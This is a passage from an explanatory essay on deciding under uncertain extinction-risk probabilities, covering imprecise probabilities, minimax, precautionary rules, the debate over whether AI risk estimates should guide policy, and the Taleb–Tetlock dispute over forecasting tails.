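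The formula also needs the probability of disaster *without* the measure, which isn't always the number that people give. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that if we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but that wouldn't mean we could stop deflecting them. For AI, the risk without any safety measures is hard to imagine, because companies have to make their systems controllable to sell them. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

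### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence about an event shouldn't assign it a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the alternative with an imaginary committee, whose members each have an exact probability and together represent one person's beliefs. If the person has seen a coin land heads on about half of 100 tosses, all the members say roughly 50%. If the person knows nothing about the coin, the members' answers range from 0 to 100%. Someone who had to give one number might say 50% for both coins, despite having evidence about only the first.

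Suppose the committee's probabilities for our disaster run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year. Every member supports the $1 billion measure and opposes the $100 trillion one, but they split over the $1 trillion one. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes options like these as incomparable, which isn't the same as equally good. If acting and not acting were equally good, a $1 billion discount would make acting the better choice, but here the committee would still be split. The main objection to sets of probabilities is that they give no answer in exactly the cases where the decision depends on the probability.

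The philosopher Adam Elga has a related objection. Imagine a bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, followed by a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Anyone who takes both is certain to make $5, but someone who gives rain a wide enough range of probabilities could apparently turn down both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga hasn't established his case against such ranges.

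Probability ranges can be calibrated in a sense. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proposes adding up the lower ends of a forecaster's ranges, then the upper ends, and checking that the number of events that happen falls between the two totals. A forecaster who gives 1–5% to each of 1,000 events is calibrated if between 10 and 50 happen. But a forecaster who always says 0–100% is calibrated too. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, address this by defining "sharp" calibration, which requires that no method with narrower ranges is also calibrated.

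Rewarding people for reporting their ranges honestly is also hard. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1–5% can calculate only a range of expected scores for each report, so it may be unclear which report is best. Earlier researchers proved several impossibility theorems about scoring rules for ranges. Singh and colleagues get around them by having the decision maker tell forecasters which methods might be used to turn a range into a decision, such as averaging it or taking the worst case, and then pick one at random so that forecasters can't tailor their answers to it.

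Good decisions don't require forecasts to be calibrated in every respect. Höltgen proves that choosing by expected value gives the best total result over a series of decisions if the forecasts are calibrated within each group of events with the same stakes. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) similarly finds that a weaker standard, "decision calibration", is enough for a cautious decision maker to act on forecasts without adjusting them. But extinction is the only event in its group. The number of extinctions this century will be 0 or 1, both outside the range 0.01 to 0.05, so a forecast of 1–5% will fail Höltgen's test whatever happens.

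### Planning for the worst

A split committee needs a decision rule. The best-studied one is minimax, which means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the range of probabilities. For the $1 trillion measure, the worst case is a risk of 1 in 100. At that risk, doing nothing has an expected loss of $100 trillion a year, while acting costs $1 trillion and leaves an expected loss of $90 trillion, so the minimax choice is to act.

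That decision didn't depend on the lower end of the range, which is why critics call minimax too pessimistic. Under minimax, people who can rule out less have to pay more, and someone who couldn't rule out any probability would have to pay up to $1 quadrillion a year for this measure, about eight times what the world produces annually. Grünwald and Halpern reply that the limits of a range are sometimes natural, and that minimax often leads to the same choice as a single, evenly spread probability distribution. Humanity's long survival provides a reasonable upper limit for natural causes of extinction, but people disagree about the upper limit for AI or engineered pandemics.

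Learning something can also widen a range of probabilities. Suppose a magician tosses a fair coin and then produces a second result that always matches the first or is always its opposite, but you don't know which. Before the first toss, the chance that the second result is heads is 50%. After you see the first toss, it could be anything from 0 to 100%. In such cases, the minimax choice after seeing the evidence can differ from the minimax choice made in advance. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that participants learned nothing from a course because their ranges widened.

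Precautionary rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that when survival is at stake we should ask for evidence of no harm instead of evidence of harm. They also think uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, just as doubts about a pilot's skills are a reason to get off the plane while you still can. To exclude frivolous claims, they limit the rule to systemic risks that can multiply, as an infection does when each patient infects several others.

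Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, object that someone still has to decide which claims are frivolous. Without a way to screen them, anyone who can tell a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. If claims are screened for plausibility, the rule still depends on an unstated probability.

Another approach is to look for measures that would help in many disasters. McMillan and colleagues recommend stress tests and resilience planning, and report that the banking sector has suggested planning for scenarios that assume disruptions *will* happen. A town can find out whether its hospital would survive a month without grid power without estimating the chance of a solar storm. This can't replace probabilities entirely, because the town still has to decide which scenarios are worth preparing for, and a generator won't help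 against a threat that kills everyone.

### Should extinction probabilities influence policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to justify costly policies. They believe that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a tested theory or a record of good judgment, and that none of these is available for AI. (Their thought experiment about forecasters F and G was part of the case against relying on records.)

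Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing their models openly owes those companies an explanation, and the median estimate from a survey isn't enough. They think the burden of proof should fall on the people asking for restrictions, since those people rely on high estimates.

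They worry partly about calculations like the ones above. When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, the argument starts to resemble Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. In the formula, $p^*$ approaches zero as $L$ grows, so almost any probability would justify almost any cost.

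They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. If a measure has other benefits worth $B$ a year, the break-even probability becomes

$$p^* = \frac{C - B}{rL}.$$

When $B$ is at least as large as $C$, the measure is worthwhile at any probability, as long as it doesn't increase the risk. Such measures are a sensible place to start, but a government that adopted *only* these would be acting as if the risk were at the bottom of the range, which is just as one-sided as minimax.

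Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers are still making estimates. "Negligible" is a vague claim about probability. If two officials call a risk "very unlikely", one could mean 1 in a million and the other 10%, and neither would notice that they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is an estimate of the sign of $r$.

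Another reader, commenting on their essay, makes what seems to me the strongest objection to using ignorance as a reason for inaction: if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. As with the safety reports on colliders, even a modest chance that a very low estimate is wrong can greatly raise the overall probability. The reader accepts that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asks that they also help if it is high.

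This doesn't fully answer the political argument. A government can lack the grounds to restrict people without believing they are safe, just as a court can acquit a defendant without believing they are innocent. The argument is most convincing against coercive policies that place most of the burden on a few people. It is much weaker against public spending on research, since governments already have to make contested guesses about wars and epidemics when they set their budgets.

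### Better estimates or more awareness?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, wrote a paper with Philip Tetlock in 2013. Tetlock says the paper recognised that their approaches complement each other, while Taleb says it claimed the exact opposite. They disagree about whether we should try to estimate the probability of disasters more accurately or concentrate on protecting ourselves from systemic risk.

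In 2020 Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade", because forecasting tournaments ask whether an event will pass some threshold when what matters is how far past it the event goes. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the mathematics. Let $P_x$ be the probability that a pandemic kills more than $x$ people. The expected deaths from pandemics that pass a threshold $K$ are

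$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x\,dx.$$

A tournament can ask about $P_K$, but the integral may be much larger than the first term. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people, and that beyond this point $P_x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. If we cap the toll at the world's eight billion people, the expected deaths depend heavily on $\alpha$:

| Tail exponent $\alpha$ | Expected deaths |
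|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 |
| 1.1 | 69,000 |
| 0.7 | 470,000 |

A forecaster who got the 1% exactly right could still be wrong about the expected deaths by a factor of 23. Taleb and colleagues put the exponent for pandemics below 1, where the average would be infinite without the cap. The probability still matters, because halving the 1% would halve the expected deaths in every row of the table. So we need to know both the chance of passing the threshold and the shape of the tail beyond it.

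Tetlock and colleagues reply that their research was never meant to measure tails. Its purpose was to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, and the organisers chose events that they thought had a 10–90% chance of happening. They illustrate the benefit with curves that are hypothetical but roughly based on real tournament results:

| Share of real threats detected | Superforecasters' false alarm rate | Regular forecasters' false alarm rate |
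|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

They think forecasters should try to reduce the false alarms in every row, and policymakers should choose the row, because that choice depends on values. One way to choose is to use the break-even formula and sound the alarm whenever $p$ is above $p^*$. For systemic risks, Taleb wants society to be near the bottom row, where the superforecasters' advantage shrinks to 6 percentage points.

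Tetlock and colleagues also concede that the benefit of their methods probably falls towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) provides some evidence on slower and less common events. It reports that specialists in nuclear proliferation had fewer false alarms than non-specialists at every level of detection, but specialists in border changes didn't have such a consistent advantage.

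Taleb and colleagues ask whether raising an estimate of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done if briefings in late 2019 had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Both have a point, because a better estimate changes a decision only if it crosses that decision's break-even probability, and far more measures have a break-even point between 1% and 10% than between 15% and 17%. It is harder to know whether anyone could have reliably produced the 10% estimate. Even Karger and colleagues, who want to improve forecasts of existential risk, say that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the task.

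### Good decisions for bad reasons

A person can support the right measure for a bad reason, such as a horoscope. The $1 billion measure makes sense at any probability above one in a million a year, so an evaluator who asks only about that measure will approve of a careful analyst, someone frightened by a film and someone who agrees with whatever the lecturer says. Dunwoody notes another version of this problem. Some psychologists argue that evolution favoured certain false beliefs because one kind of mistake did much more harm than the other. Such beliefs could lead to good decisions while the harm from each mistake stayed the same, but to bad ones once it changed.

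The organisers of the weekend course could make the test harder by raising the price until each participant refuses to pay. The terrified filmgoer might still support the measure at $10 trillion a year, long after the analyst has dropped out. But the highest price that someone accepts only reveals the product $prL$. Suppose a participant would pay up to $100 billion a year before the course and up to $1 trillion after it. Any one of these changes would explain the increase:

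| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of the disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of the risk that the measure removes | A tenth | All of it |
| Value of preventing one death | $10 million | $100 million |

Only the top row shows a change in the participant's estimate of the risk. In the bottom row, the course has changed the participant's values, perhaps by persuading them that money matters less than they thought. That change may be justified, but it doesn't correct an error about how likely the disaster is. To find out which change took place, the organisers could also ask what participants would pay to prevent an asteroid impact, in a question that states the probability and the share of the risk the payment would remove. If that answer also rises tenfold, the course has probably changed participants' values rather than their estimate of the risk.
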